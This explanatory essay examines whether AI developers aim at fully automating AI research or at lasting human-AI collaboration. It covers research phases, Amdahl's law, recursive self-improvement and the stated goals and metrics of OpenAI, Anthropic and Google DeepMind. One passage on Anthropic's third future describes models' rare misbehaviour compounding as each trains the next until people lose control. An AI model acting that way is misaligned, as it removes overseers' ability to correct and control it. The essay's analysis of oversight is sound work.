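# Full automation of AI research and human-AI collaboration as goals of AI developers

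## What is being automated when AI research is automated?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is all the work of making better AI models, from choosing questions to writing code, running experiments and judging results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The companies that build the most capable models now give much of it to agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. Some of these companies aim for full automation, in which AI does every part of AI R&D, including choosing what to work on, without waiting for people. Some researchers instead argue for human-AI collaboration, in which people and AI share the research and people keep a lasting role in its decisions.

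*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the phrase "automating AI research" to any use of AI to carry out parts of the research pipeline. This ranges from an AI system that only suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. To place a company or a proposal on that range, one needs a list of the tasks that researchers do.

### Six phases of a research project

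Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to help here, because it includes tasks as broad as analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho therefore drew up a finer list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They collected more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since used the same six phases to sort its agents' work.

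An invented project illustrates the phases. A team that trains language models suspects that its collection of maths problems contains too many near-copies. In the *decide* phase, the team chooses to investigate this over a dozen other questions and gives the project a budget of computing time. Deciding also covers what to continue and what to drop, so the team returns to this phase whenever the project runs into trouble. In the *design* phase, the team plans to train one small model on the full collection and another on a collection without near-copies, keeping everything else equal. It will repeat each training three times from different random starting points, so that it doesn't mistake luck for an effect. In the *build* phase, the team produces the code and data: a program that finds near-copies, the two collections, and a set of new maths problems for testing the trained models.

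The team then starts the six training runs. The *run* phase includes monitoring them, keeping the machines working and, at a company with customers, keeping the service that answers their requests reliable. When one run stalls at three in the morning, someone has to notice, find the faulty machine and restart the job. In *analyse*, the team finds that the models trained without near-copies score two points higher on average, and has to work out why. The difference may be no larger than the spread among the three repeats. The filter may have removed the easy problems along with the copies, in which case the gain has another cause. And a gain in a small model may disappear in one a thousand times larger. Finally, the team *communicates* the results in a memo to the colleagues preparing the next big model, who then have to make their own decision.

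Denain, Kwon and Ho point out that any list of this kind is limited because it describes research as people do it now. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, and they may make progress in ways that look nothing like a human project.

### A scale of delegation

The maths project could go ahead under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the question | Who designs, builds and runs | Who judges the result |
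|---|---|---|---|
| A person does the work with AI help | A person | A person; AI suggests code and spots bugs | A person |
| A person directs an agent task by task | A person | An agent, one assignment at a time: write the filter, restart the stalled run | A person, after each task |
| A person sets only the question | A person | Agents, which also choose the experiments | Agents first; a person may check the final report |
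| No person sets the question | AI | AI | AI |

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has had AI agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents proposed the hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment.

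Only the bottom row of the table is full automation. Collaboration covers the top two rows, and also the third if a person really does judge the results and everyone intends this to last. Intent matters because daily practice alone does not show which goal a developer has. A company can have a person direct each task today while it builds towards a system that needs no one. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and reports that people still heavily steer its agents.

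The clearest statement of collaboration as a goal is *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025). The two researchers, then at Meta, propose that developers build AI specifically to do AI research with people, so that both get better at it. They call this "co-improvement". People and AI would work together in every phase, from identifying problems to writing up results.

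Published rating scales resemble the table but measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's rubric runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI completes a task end to end with little or no human involvement. It rates single tasks, so AI can score 5 for watching training runs while people still make every important choice. Its middle rating, "collaborates", means that AI does large chunks under close human direction, which is narrower than collaboration as a goal. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open AI model, has a five-level scale that distinguishes the bottom two rows of the table. At level 4, AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives people define. At level 5, it also identifies the research objectives. The model's developers include level 5 as a reference point and do not claim that anyone has reached it.

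### Why deciding and analysing matter most

This dispute is more about who makes the decisions than who writes the code. Weston and Foerster reject "full automation that removes human decision-making", and the decisions sit mostly in the decide and analyse phases. People also still do more of the work in those phases. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. That fraction is weak evidence by itself, since dropping a project takes one sentence and a data filter takes hundreds of lines. Favaro and Clark say more directly that they see large gaps in Claude's judgement when it has to choose goals. They think people are, for now, still better at picking problems worth solving, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an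 approach.

Feedback is part of the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the goals of real research are often ambiguous, and that researchers may wait a long time to find out whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. In the maths project, the exam scores arrive within days, but the team wants to know whether the filter helps the next big model. That answer comes months later, mixed up with the effects of every other change. By contrast, when an agent restarts a stalled run, the result is clear at once.

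The line between these two phases and the rest is blurred, though. *ZGCM-1* rates its developers' own workflow at level 4 for experimentation and deployment, but at level 2 for the design of model architectures and learning algorithms, so people still do much of the designing too. Some of the deciding, meanwhile, can be automated. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Choosing between two ideas is a smaller job than coming up with them, but it is part of the decide phase.

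Analysis also matters because it is how people find out what happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. If agents run the maths project and also write the memo on its conclusions, a manager who reads only that memo can approve or refuse the filter but has little basis for either decision.

### Recursive self-improvement

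Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems building better successors, which in turn build better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI can assist research, that improvements in AI can reinforce that assistance, and that a research process can become autonomous enough to sustain recursive improvement. In the maths project, an agent that writes the filter is assisting research. If the filter leads to a better model, and that model writes the code for the next project faster, then the improvement has reinforced the assistance, though people still pick every project. RSI would begin when the new model picks the next project, judges the outcome and trains its own successor.

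*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes recursive self-improvement (RSI) from ordinary AI-assisted R&D by what improves. Ordinary AI-assisted R&D makes the products more efficient, for example by cutting the cost of training a model, but leaves the efficiency of the research process unchanged. RSI applies the research process to improving that process itself.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a feedback loop in which AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D, and this workforce then produces better AI systems. Earlier technologies had feedback loops too, since better chips run better chip-design tools. They argue that this loop differs in how much of the work AI does. As AI takes over more tasks from people, each advance in software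 speeds up a larger part of the next round of research.

The same authors list four things that could slow progress: diminishing returns as the easy discoveries run out, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Full automation would therefore not necessarily lead to runaway progress, since AI could do all of the research and still find each improvement harder than the last. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes weak improvement loops that still involve people as arguably already at work, but leaves open whether a fully autonomous loop would take off or fizzle out. One reason it gives for a fizzle is that feedback and evaluation may not scale fast enough at the quality required, which is also the problem with the analyse phase.

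Writers also use "self-improvement" for much smaller things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found the term applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. Weston and Foerster sort such uses by what the system can change. In classic training it can change only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while in recursive self-improvement it can also change the training data, objective, architecture and code.

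### How the human share limits the speed

A piece of arithmetic from computer engineering explains why the last human tasks attract so much attention. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, put the argument forward in 1967, and it applies to any job that has a fast part and a slow part. Let a project take one unit of time. A share p of the work speeds up by a factor s and now takes p/s. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Dividing the old time by the new time gives Amdahl's law:

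speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose the maths project takes ten weeks. Designing, building, running and writing up take eight of them, and people spend the other two choosing the question and judging the results, so p is 0.8. If agents do the eight weeks' work ten times faster, that part takes 0.8 weeks and the whole project takes 2.8, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even infinitely fast agents would leave the two human weeks, so the speed-up can never exceed 5. If agents also choose the question and judge the results, again ten times faster, then p = 1 and s = 10, the project takes one week, and the speed-up is 10. Because any remaining human work limits the speed-up, a developer who cares mainly about speed has a reason to automate that work too.

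This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck as agents produced more code. The overall speedup is even smaller when AI accelerates only a small stage of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, applies the formula to a hypothetical project in which writing the candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage twenty times faster makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster.

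The formula assumes that steps happen one after another, but the same paper points out that real workflows are not serial. The formula also treats p as fixed, while agents keep taking on new stages. As the human share shrinks, the ceiling of 1/(1 − p) rises, from 5 at p = 0.8 to 10 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.99. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds an economic model on this basis. In the model, some tasks always remain for people only, which the paper says only appears to rule out explosive progress.

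*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to AI-assisted work, treating the novel part, which needs human thought, as the share that does not speed up. It then gives the counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that a team can use the agents to take on more problems in the same time. The maths team could test several filters in its ten weeks where it used to test one, although people would then have several sets of results to judge. Not all of the slow share is human work, since a training run that needs three months of computing would still take three months with no researchers involved.

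In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computing pioneer, logged his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on searching, calculating, plotting graphs and otherwise getting into a position to think. This share is close to p, and p = 0.85 gives a ceiling of about 6.7, though the sample was one man. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results while machines do the routine work. This was an early version of collaboration as a goal. He thought this arrangement was "probably not the ultimate paradigm", and guessed that it might last 10 years or 500 before machines took over.

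The classic source for the other goal is the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which describes a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good, too, expected people and machines to do their best work in close partnership until then. Weston and Foerster differ from both men in wanting people to remain a necessary part of decision-making permanently.

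## What have AI developers said they are aiming for?

OpenAI has set dates for automating its own research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use AI to build their next models, but neither has announced a deadline for automating their research. Few developers have made lasting collaboration between humans and AI their goal, though most now promise people some role.

Outsiders can more easily hold a company to a goal that has a date, a definition, a measure of success and a stated role for people. OpenAI's target for an automated research intern came closest to having all four. Its target for an automated researcher has a date but little else that outsiders could check.

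### OpenAI's two dates

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a timetable for automating AI research on a livestream, which Altman repeated on X. OpenAI wanted an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) by September 2026, and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman called these internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal".

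According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, when someone asked Altman when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, he replied that the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 goal instead. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. An automated researcher is a narrower idea and would be easier to recognise.

Altman spoke of goals, while The Information described Pachocki's version as a "very specific prediction" about what OpenAI would have. A goal implies that the company will devote people and computing power to it, whereas a prediction can be wrong without anyone having failed at their job. OpenAI has since alternated between the two, which makes it harder to say what it has committed to.

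In an April 2026 podcast, Pachocki said the intern and the researcher differ in how long they can work autonomously and how specific their tasks have to be. The Transcript Desk transcribed the podcast in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He expected a system that year that could carry out a particular technical idea or run an evaluation in a different way, but not one that could just be told "Go improve model capability" or "Go solve alignment", alignment being the problem of getting AI to do what people intend.

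The maths project from the previous section illustrates the second criterion. An intern could follow an instruction to find the near-copies in the training data and test whether removing them helps. A researcher could start from an instruction to make the next model better at maths, and would have to think of the near-copies itself, along with a dozen other possible causes, and decide which to investigate first. As the instructions get vaguer, the system makes more of the decisions instead of the person. Pachocki similarly said that large projects still need someone with an overall vision who can recognise which pieces fit together.

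He did not specify how many days of work, or how vague a task, a system must handle to count as a researcher rather than an intern. OpenAI did define the intern, as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition does not mention the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this first target. It also reported "strong progress" towards building the researcher, but did not publish a matching definition of it.

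### From "fully automated" to "under human supervision"

OpenAI's descriptions of the 2028 system have changed several times, mostly in what they say about people.

| When | Who | The system | The role for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Altman, on X | "a true automated AI researcher" | Not mentioned with the goal |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, to MIT Technology Review | A group of agents that tackles complex problems independently | "in charge and setting the goals" |
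| April 2026 | Pachocki, on a podcast | "a fully automated researcher" | Less supervision and vaguer instructions over time |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | AI does "a significant fraction of our research" | "in tandem with our own researchers" |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | "an automated AI researcher" | "human supervision" |

The phrase "fully automated" came partly from reporters. Altman used the adjective "true" on X, but Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, both described a "fully automated" researcher that week. Pachocki then used the phrase himself in the April podcast.

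The largest change came in June 2026 with *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a statement of OpenAI's plans. Building an automated AI researcher is still the first of its three goals. Altman and Pachocki describe this as a system that will "increasingly automate the research process itself" while remaining steerable, accountable and connected to people. They write that OpenAI *may* have a significant fraction of its research done by AI by March 2028, and call this an "internal belief". They also reject wider automation: "Entirely automating everything is not the future we want." They think it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they see deciding what is worth doing as a key long-term role for people.

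The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted the June plan as a retreat from fully autonomous research, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. The new wording certainly describes a less demanding goal than the "true automated AI researcher" of the previous October. If agents did 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028 and people did the rest, Altman and Pachocki could say that their June expectation had come true, but it would be much harder to say that OpenAI had built such a researcher.

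Pachocki had already described a human role before June. In March he told MIT Technology Review that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals", in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. He also imagined "a whole research lab in a data center", with a handful of people doing work that once took a large organisation, and worried about how much power this would concentrate. People could set the goals in such a lab while making very few of its research decisions.

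In September OpenAI returned to the stronger target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It did not mention a fraction, and it added that the system would work under human supervision. It also narrowed the system's stated purpose to progress on deep learning and alignment, whereas the March plan had covered mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry, economics and politics.

Supervision can range from checking every experiment to setting one broad question in January and reading the report in March. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took the 2028 system to be one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI's wording doesn't rule this out. OpenAI's account of what people still decide, including whether to scale up, pause or release a system, describes the company in 2026, not which of these decisions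 people would still make in 2028. The company's remark that humans are "still central to AI development", which Udinmwen (2026) reported in November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, also describes only 2026.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, September 2026) suggests that OpenAI has not worked this out. The first of the company's priorities in the essay includes "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". Pachocki writes that the core challenge is to reach automated research in a way that keeps people involved in the continued improvement and leaves the future in human hands, not just to reach it. This presents the human role as something OpenAI hopes to find, which is more candid than "under human supervision".

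In the essay, Pachocki also writes that OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He adds that he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research, especially in the short term, is the right thing for the research community to do collectively. In its other statement of the same day, OpenAI argues that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid RSI "an outcome we should pursue", and that whether to go ahead must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. The company also says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

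On balance, OpenAI has changed its description of the goal more than the goal itself. The name of the system and the date are the same as in October 2025, the company's research is still directed towards RSI, and Pachocki was already talking about people setting goals before OpenAI softened its wording. OpenAI has added a public promise of supervision, which it could later be asked to explain. The best evidence of a changed goal would be a list of decisions that people will still make after March 2028, and OpenAI has not published one.

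### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic has published a definition of full automation but no target date. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. *When AI builds itself* includes a timeline of Anthropic's working methods. In the last stage, called "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", agents build and train models themselves. Anthropic thinks this is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. It describes three possible futures but not a plan for getting there.

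In the first future, progress stalls. More computing power and data may be unable to produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design that all current frontier models use. Shortages of chips or electricity, or a sudden shock to the supply of either, could also hold progress back. Anthropic considers this future unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. Even if progress stalled, it would expect existing AI to bring large changes, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

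In the second future, AI does most of the development work while people continue to set research directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. People and AI would also work together on ways to verify the AI's output. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward this future. It argues that breakthroughs on the scale of the Transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at that kind of work. So even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, each researcher would direct far more work than before.

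The third future is full recursive self-improvement. The speed of progress would then depend on the available computing power and on how quickly the AI finds more efficient methods. People would spend most of their effort overseeing and checking a growing "virtual lab" run by AI. Anthropic is least certain how alignment would go in this future. The models might find solutions that people have missed, or might be wise enough to stop if they found none. But the rare misbehaviour of today's models could also build up as each generation trains the next, until people lose control. Life outside the laboratory would still change more slowly, since even a very capable AI could not learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades of use.

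The second future looks a lot like human-AI collaboration, but Anthropic presents it as a forecast. The company does not say it would stop there to keep people in charge of research directions, or that it prefers the second future to the third. Weston and Foerster differ mainly in that they want developers to choose the collaborative arrangement and build for it.

Anthropic states a clearer preference about pace. It thinks the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development so that alignment research and society can catch up. It expects that it would slow down if there were a reliable way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so. This preference doesn't settle what Anthropic is aiming for, because slower development could still end in full automation.

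Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the piece, estimated in his personal newsletter that there is a 60% or greater chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He called this a reluctant view and doubted that society was ready. The date is nine months after OpenAI's, and the system he describes would need people less than the one OpenAI says it wants. His estimate is a forecast about the whole field, not an Anthropic target.

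### Google DeepMind's promise of oversight

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026, described its aims in an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. Here the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model. Anthropic uses it only for a system that can do this work without them. Kavukcuoglu's claim that self-improvement is happening now is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that it has not yet achieved it.

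Kavukcuoglu also said that Google would maintain human oversight to reduce the risks of increasingly capable systems. A Taiwanese account of the interview, *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), reports that Google's long-term goal is still to be the first to reach AGI, but that it will not completely withdraw human supervision because it wants to avoid losing control of systems that exceed human abilities.

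This promise is minimal, because a company could withdraw most of its supervision and still keep it. Kavukcuoglu also gave no date for AGI, and its exact definition remains unsettled. People currently do much more than the promise requires. The News International cites a company safety report in which about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions, a share that could fall close to zero without breaking the promise.

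Oversight is also a different role from collaboration. In the maths project, a manager who can stop the training runs has oversight, even if agents chose the question, designed the comparison and interpreted the scores. In a collaboration, people would help make those choices. By promising "supervision" and "oversight" respectively, OpenAI and Google commit to having people monitor the work, but not to having people keep doing research.

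### Who has made collaboration the goal?

Weston and Foerster do make that promise with co-improvement, which they expect to be faster and safer than leaving people out. They give no date. Both worked at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, at the time, but their proposal is addressed to the field and does not commit Meta to anything.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the company's own aim in a public letter of July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly so far, and that it wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own purposes. He contrasted this with a centralised effort to automate all valuable work. People would direct the AI under both this aim and co-improvement, but Zuckerberg was writing about what Meta's users would do with AI. Meta could automate all of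 its own research and still give everyone a personal superintelligence, so Zuckerberg neither adopted nor rejected Weston and Foerster's proposal in the letter.

Thinking Machines Lab, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati launched in February 2025, said in its founding statement that it would build AI systems that work collaboratively with people, instead of focusing solely on fully autonomous ones. The word "solely" leaves room for autonomous systems too. The statement is about how people in general will use AI, not how the company will do its own research.

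OpenAI now uses some of the same language. Altman and Pachocki write that solving alignment will require AI systems that "iterate alongside us", testing ideas, finding mistakes and exploring alternatives. Their June statement about people deciding what is worth doing fits the definition of human-AI collaboration if it applies to AI research, but it was about people's role in general, and they still plan to build an automated researcher.

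### Why announce a date?

Altman said OpenAI published its internal goals because the potential effects were so large that openness was in the public interest. OpenAI has since said that it wants an informed public debate about automated research, hopes that other companies will disclose similar information, and believes that the law should require developers to track their progress towards RSI in public. Giving a date supports these aims because governments then know roughly how long they have to prepare.

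People at several companies have issued similar warnings without giving a date. Clark reproduces a joint statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and people from Meta and Thinking Machines Lab. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Warning the public is therefore a stated motive.

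There is partial evidence that the goal helps OpenAI coordinate its staff. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research if it focused on this more, but has not made it a priority because it sees RSI and automated alignment research as urgent. The goal therefore influenced a choice between projects. In the April podcast he also said that the company sets aside a large block of computing power for the methods it expects to scale best, even when spreading it across smaller projects would bring quicker gains. Neither example shows that the *date* made a difference, or that staff needed to hear it on a livestream. The claim that a public deadline focuses staff more than a private one is an inference.

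The evidence that OpenAI announced its timetable to appeal to investors is circumstantial. It presented the timetable in the week it completed a restructuring that, as Shah notes, opened new ways to raise capital. Altman's summary of the livestream also covered commitments to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of around $1.4 trillion over the years. He said the company was comfortable with this because it expected its revenue and its models' capabilities to grow. An automated researcher by 2028 would help justify that spending. But Altman did not give this as a reason for announcing the date, and his statement that the company might totally fail was unlikely to reassure investors.

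Recruiting is another plausible motive, though there is even less evidence for it. The Information called the automated researcher a "holy grail" that companies like OpenAI had long pursued, and people who share that ambition may prefer an employer that promises to achieve it soon. OpenAI has not mentioned hiring in any of its statements about the timetable.

Competition is a better-documented motive. Pachocki says outright that OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement to stay at the frontier. But this explains why OpenAI has the goal more than why it gave a date, since a rival could have the same motive without saying when it expects to succeed.

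### The stated goals side by side

The table separates OpenAI's two targets because they differ in almost everything except the company that set them.

| Developer | Aim | Date | Definition | Measure | Role for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: intern | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Does well-defined research tasks, including some of a few days | OpenAI's own measurements | Direct the work |
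| OpenAI: researcher | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Works for longer on vaguer tasks; no threshold | None announced | Supervise; specific decisions not listed |
| Anthropic | No target; expects largely automated development | None | For full RSI: AI designs and develops its successor autonomously | None for a target | Set directions and judge results, or only oversee, depending on the future |
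| Google DeepMind | To reach AGI first | None | Unsettled | None announced | Oversight, never completely withdrawn |
| Meta | Personal superintelligence for everyone | None | Broad | None announced | Direct their own AI; role in Meta's research not stated |
| Weston and Foerster | Co-improvement | None | AI built to do AI research with people | No numerical target | A lasting part in research decisions |
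| Thinking Machines Lab | AI that works with people | None | Broad | None announced | Collaborate with AI; role in its own research not stated |

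## How do developers measure whether they have reached a target?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but they measure different things: how long agents run, how often they finish a task, what share of the work they lead, and how fast the resulting models improve. A high figure on one measure doesn't guarantee a high figure on another. In the maths project, agents could run for a hundred hours and complete every task the team gave them without making the next model better at maths, because near-copies weren't what limited its performance.

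### Running time, spending and code

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how long its agents ran, measured in agent-workdays of eight hours. Before June, its research organisation used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays, but by mid-August it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

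Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions that 3.1 may sound like three additional researchers for every person. The figure measures only how long agents were running. Four agents that each spend eight hours failing to fix the same bug add four agent-workdays to the total, while an agent that fixes it in ten minutes adds about a fiftieth of one. Better agents could therefore lower the figure.

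Spending has the same weakness. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI calculates these figures from the prices it charges customers, so they are not its own costs. They suggest that researchers find agents worth using, although the researchers don't pay for them.

Counts of code and experiments are a little closer to research. Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power than in 2025. It expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks that agents can't do take up a growing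 share of researchers' time, as in Amdahl's law.

OpenAI's most persuasive activity figure is a drop in researchers' requests for technical help in one of its main internal support channels. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting have also seen fewer people come, and one has ended its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. No one stopped asking for help just to improve a statistic, so the drop is decent evidence that agents have taken over some real work, though it covers only troubleshooting.

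### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI also estimates how often its agents succeed. An AI classifier goes through the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The Rundown AI gives these results from OpenAI's November report:

| Time the task would take a person | Success rate, March 2026 | Success rate, October 2026 |
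|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% includes only tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. Results also vary by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process by which a trained model answers requests. An agent watching a training run soon finds out whether it was right, while inference code has to fit into a large existing system, where a mistake may take longer to appear.

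The models have improved since March, but researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, and The Rundown AI notes that better delegation could explain part of the rise. Some invented proportions show how large this effect could be. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If a fifth of all tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers delegate more monitoring, until it makes up two fifths of the tasks, the rate rises to 47% without any improvement in the agents. To separate the two causes, OpenAI could give each new model the same set of tasks.

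In its September analysis, OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is sensible, since guessing would only add noise. But it probably excludes many of the tasks that matter most to the dispute over full automation, because research decisions take a long time to show results. Agents also do very little high-level planning at OpenAI, so the success rates mostly measure how well they carry out people's plans.

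Agents needed help even in that work. An intervention is a point at which a person corrects, redirects or takes over from an agent during a task. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one. However, a count of interventions gives equal weight to very different kinds of help, such as telling an agent which folder the data is in and telling it that it has spent five hours answering the wrong question.

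### Has OpenAI built its research intern?

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the result. This self-assessment matters more because the definition is loose. OpenAI specified only how long the tasks should be, up to a few days of a skilled person's time, and not how often the system must succeed, so a system that completes one such task in ten would meet the definition.

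The success rates above also stop at eight hours, about one working day. In October, the success rate was about a quarter lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours. If each further doubling in length lowered it by the same proportion, agents would complete about 27% of tasks that take one to two working days and about 20% of those that take two to four. This rough extrapolation rests on only two data points, but it suggests that an agent working alone would fail at most multi-day tasks.

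The definition of the intern includes "under human direction", so a task still counts if a researcher corrects the agent along the way, and the success rate with help should be higher. METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Agents may do so much better on METR's tasks because those tasks have answers that someone can check, while OpenAI's researchers delegate whatever they are working on.

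OpenAI's statement is therefore true by the company's own definition, but that definition is weak. The target would have been harder to meet if OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that the intern must complete, for example, 80% of a fixed set of three-day tasks with no more than two interventions each. OpenAI still has time to set such a standard for the automated researcher it wants by March 2028.

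### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic measures how much of its research AI leads, which is closer to what full automation means. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced this measure in September 2026. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes Anthropic's method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The Rundown AI explains that Anthropic weights the tasks by human working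 time, so a week's work counts for more than an hour's.

At level 4, "leads", Claude does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Anthropic found no kind of work at level 5, full autonomy. More than 90% of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or higher.

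Claude both gathers the evidence and grades it, which is an obvious weakness. Using a separate model for grading keeps the investigator from grading its own work, but two versions of Claude may make the same errors. If both tend to accept an agent's own account of what it did, the grader will not catch the investigator's mistake. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

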